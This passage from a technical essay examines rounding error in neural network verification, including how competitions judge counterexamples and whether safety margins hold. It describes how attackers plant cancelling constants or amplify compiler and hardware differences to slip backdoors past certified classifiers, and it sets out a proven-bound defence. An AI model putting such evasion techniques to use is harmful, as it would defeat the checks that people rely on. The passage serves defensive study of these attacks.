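The organisers of the verification competition have to decide how to treat such cases. In earlier years, they accepted a counterexample if it violated the property to within a fixed tolerance. But loosening the constraints changes the property being checked, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another returned a valid counterexample to the loosened one.

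For 2026, Ladner and colleagues changed the rule for counterexamples. The input must now lie exactly within the stated region, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10^−4, the tool that found the counterexample gets full points, but tools that reported a proof aren't penalised.

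Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise and say that it doesn't fully remove the numerical problem. Using the same software every time makes the verdict repeatable, but the same input might still give a different verdict on another machine. A tolerance of 10^−4 is small compared with the ε of 0.01 or 0.05 that researchers used for ACAS Xu. The tolerance is harder to disregard for Top-1 equivalence, because a difference of any size can change which output ranks first.

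### The case for a safety margin

Many engineers would say that a small margin is enough to handle rounding error. If ordinary rounding changes the outputs by a millionth, they can prove ε-equivalence for a slightly smaller ε than they need.

Measurements on ordinary networks support this. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* reports tests of three image classifiers with three compilers, on a CPU and a GPU, using 100 images per classifier. On those images, compilation always changed the outputs, but never by more than a millionth, and it changed none of the predictions. The paper calls this "observable" equivalence, meaning that the top prediction stays the same on a sample of inputs.

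Murray searched more actively for failures. The experiments used a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and relies on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the winning class's lead can change as the input changes. If the lead on an image is more than L × r, no change of size r or less can alter the class. Murray tested three ordinary image classifiers in 32-bit arithmetic, searching around every certified test image at the standard distances of 0.141 to 0.3, and found no image that violated a certificate. Counterexamples existed for specially constructed images, but only at distances of about 0.000002 or less.

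Loose bounds can also act as an accidental margin. CROWN, a predecessor of α,β-CROWN, could only certify images that were robust by some margin. It proved robustness for 29 of Jia and Rinard's 32 original digit images but for none of the dimmed ones on which they had attacked MIPVerify.

### How an adversary can use up the margin

The margin argument assumes that rounding errors stay small, and whoever chooses the weights can make them large. Suppose an attacker rewrites the altered network in the small example as

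y′ = 2.0 · ReLU(1.0x + 1,000,000) − 2,000,000

For x between 0 and 1, this still equals 2x in exact arithmetic, so the certificate for ε = 0.04 still holds for the functions. But near a million, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart. At x = 0.9, the program stores the hidden value as 1,000,000.875 and outputs 1.75 instead of 1.8. The reference outputs about 1.835, so the programs differ by about 0.085, more than twice the certified tolerance.

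Murray did the same to full-sized classifiers by adding a constant of one to four million to each neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the exact-arithmetic certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the program classified differently. Murray also found 204 such failures on a set of clothing images and 370 on CIFAR-10, all at the standard distances, and the search could have missed others.

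The compiler attack also works by amplification. Suppose that, when the trigger is present, a neuron's sum is 5.000000 in the original program and 5.000001 after compilation. With a bias of −5, ReLU outputs 0 in the original and 0.000001 in the compiled version. A weight of one million in the next layer turns these outputs into 0 and 1, which is enough to switch on a backdoor. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes a related attack that moves a decision boundary very close to a chosen input. It then amplifies the differences between chips so that the prediction changes only on the hardware the attacker selected.

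Jia and Rinard showed that CROWN's loose bounds offer no protection against an attacker who designs the network. They built a network that CROWN certified as robust around a chosen input, then found inputs that broke the claim in all five ways of running it. They therefore reject informal remedies such as proving robustness for changes of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, since nothing guarantees that the gap is wide enough.

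The evidence for and against relying on margins comes mostly from different kinds of networks. Margins were sufficient on networks that nobody designed to break them and failed on networks built to break them. An engineer who trained and compressed the network in-house has good reason to expect small errors, but an engineer who downloaded it should not rely on an unproved margin.

### A margin with a proof

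Murray's remedy is to calculate how large the rounding errors can get for the particular weights. When a neuron adds n products, the error is at most about

n × u × (the sum of the products' sizes)

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, or 2^−24 in 32-bit arithmetic. This limit holds whatever the order of the additions. For the three-term sum with 10^16, where u is 2^−53, it allows an error of almost 7, so a certifier could not mistake the result for a reliable 1.

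The method carries these limits through the network. At each layer, it multiplies the old error by the most that the layer can stretch it and adds the new rounding error. It certifies an image only if

lead > L × r + rounding error at the image + largest rounding error within distance r

Large cancelling constants make the last two terms large. On the tampered classifiers, the method certified nothing at the standard distances.

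On ordinary networks, this protection usually lowers the share of inputs certified as robust only slightly. The table gives the share of test inputs that Murray certified. For the last column, the certifier also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used the measurements to tighten the bound.

| Task | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
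| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Particle collisions | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The CIFAR-10 network's inputs are much larger relative to the distance r than those of the network for 62 characters, which makes its worst-case rounding errors larger. The two networks have the same hidden layers, so size doesn't explain the loss.

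The method's mathematics has a machine-checked proof, but the program that implements it does not. The proof also assumes standard floating-point rules. It needs different constants for chips that replace very small numbers with zero, and specialised accelerators may follow other rules altogether.

### What would settle the question for equivalence

Murray's experiments concern the robustness of single networks. A similar test for equivalence certificates would take pairs that a tool such as VeryDiff has already certified, calculate proven limits for E and E′, and count how many pairs still meet the required tolerance. In the rewritten example, E′ is 0.0625, so the engineer would learn that the programs are guaranteed to agree only to within about 0.1. If most honestly compressed pairs passed and tampered pairs like this one failed, the margin would no longer depend on an assumption about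 who chose the weights.

For Top-1 and δ-Top-1 equivalence, the verifier would have to prove that the altered network's winning class leads by more than 2E′ instead of more than zero. It would also have to allow for errors of up to 2E in the reference network's lead. Researchers would need to measure how many certificates still meet this stricter requirement.

If the proven limits were too loose, the next best evidence would be a directed search for failures on real devices. The search should cover several chips and libraries, and include networks built by attackers who know which chips and libraries the engineer will use. Any failure would show that an informal margin is unsafe, though finding none wouldn't prove it safe.

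Compressed networks often use low-precision formats, which are the hardest case. In 16-bit floating point, u is 2^−11, so for a neuron with 3,072 inputs the limit on rounding error is about 1.5 times the sum of the products' absolute values. Murray's method certified nothing at that precision. Integer arithmetic avoids the problem of summation order, so a bit-exact proof can cover the altered program. A reference network that runs in floating point still needs its own limit E.
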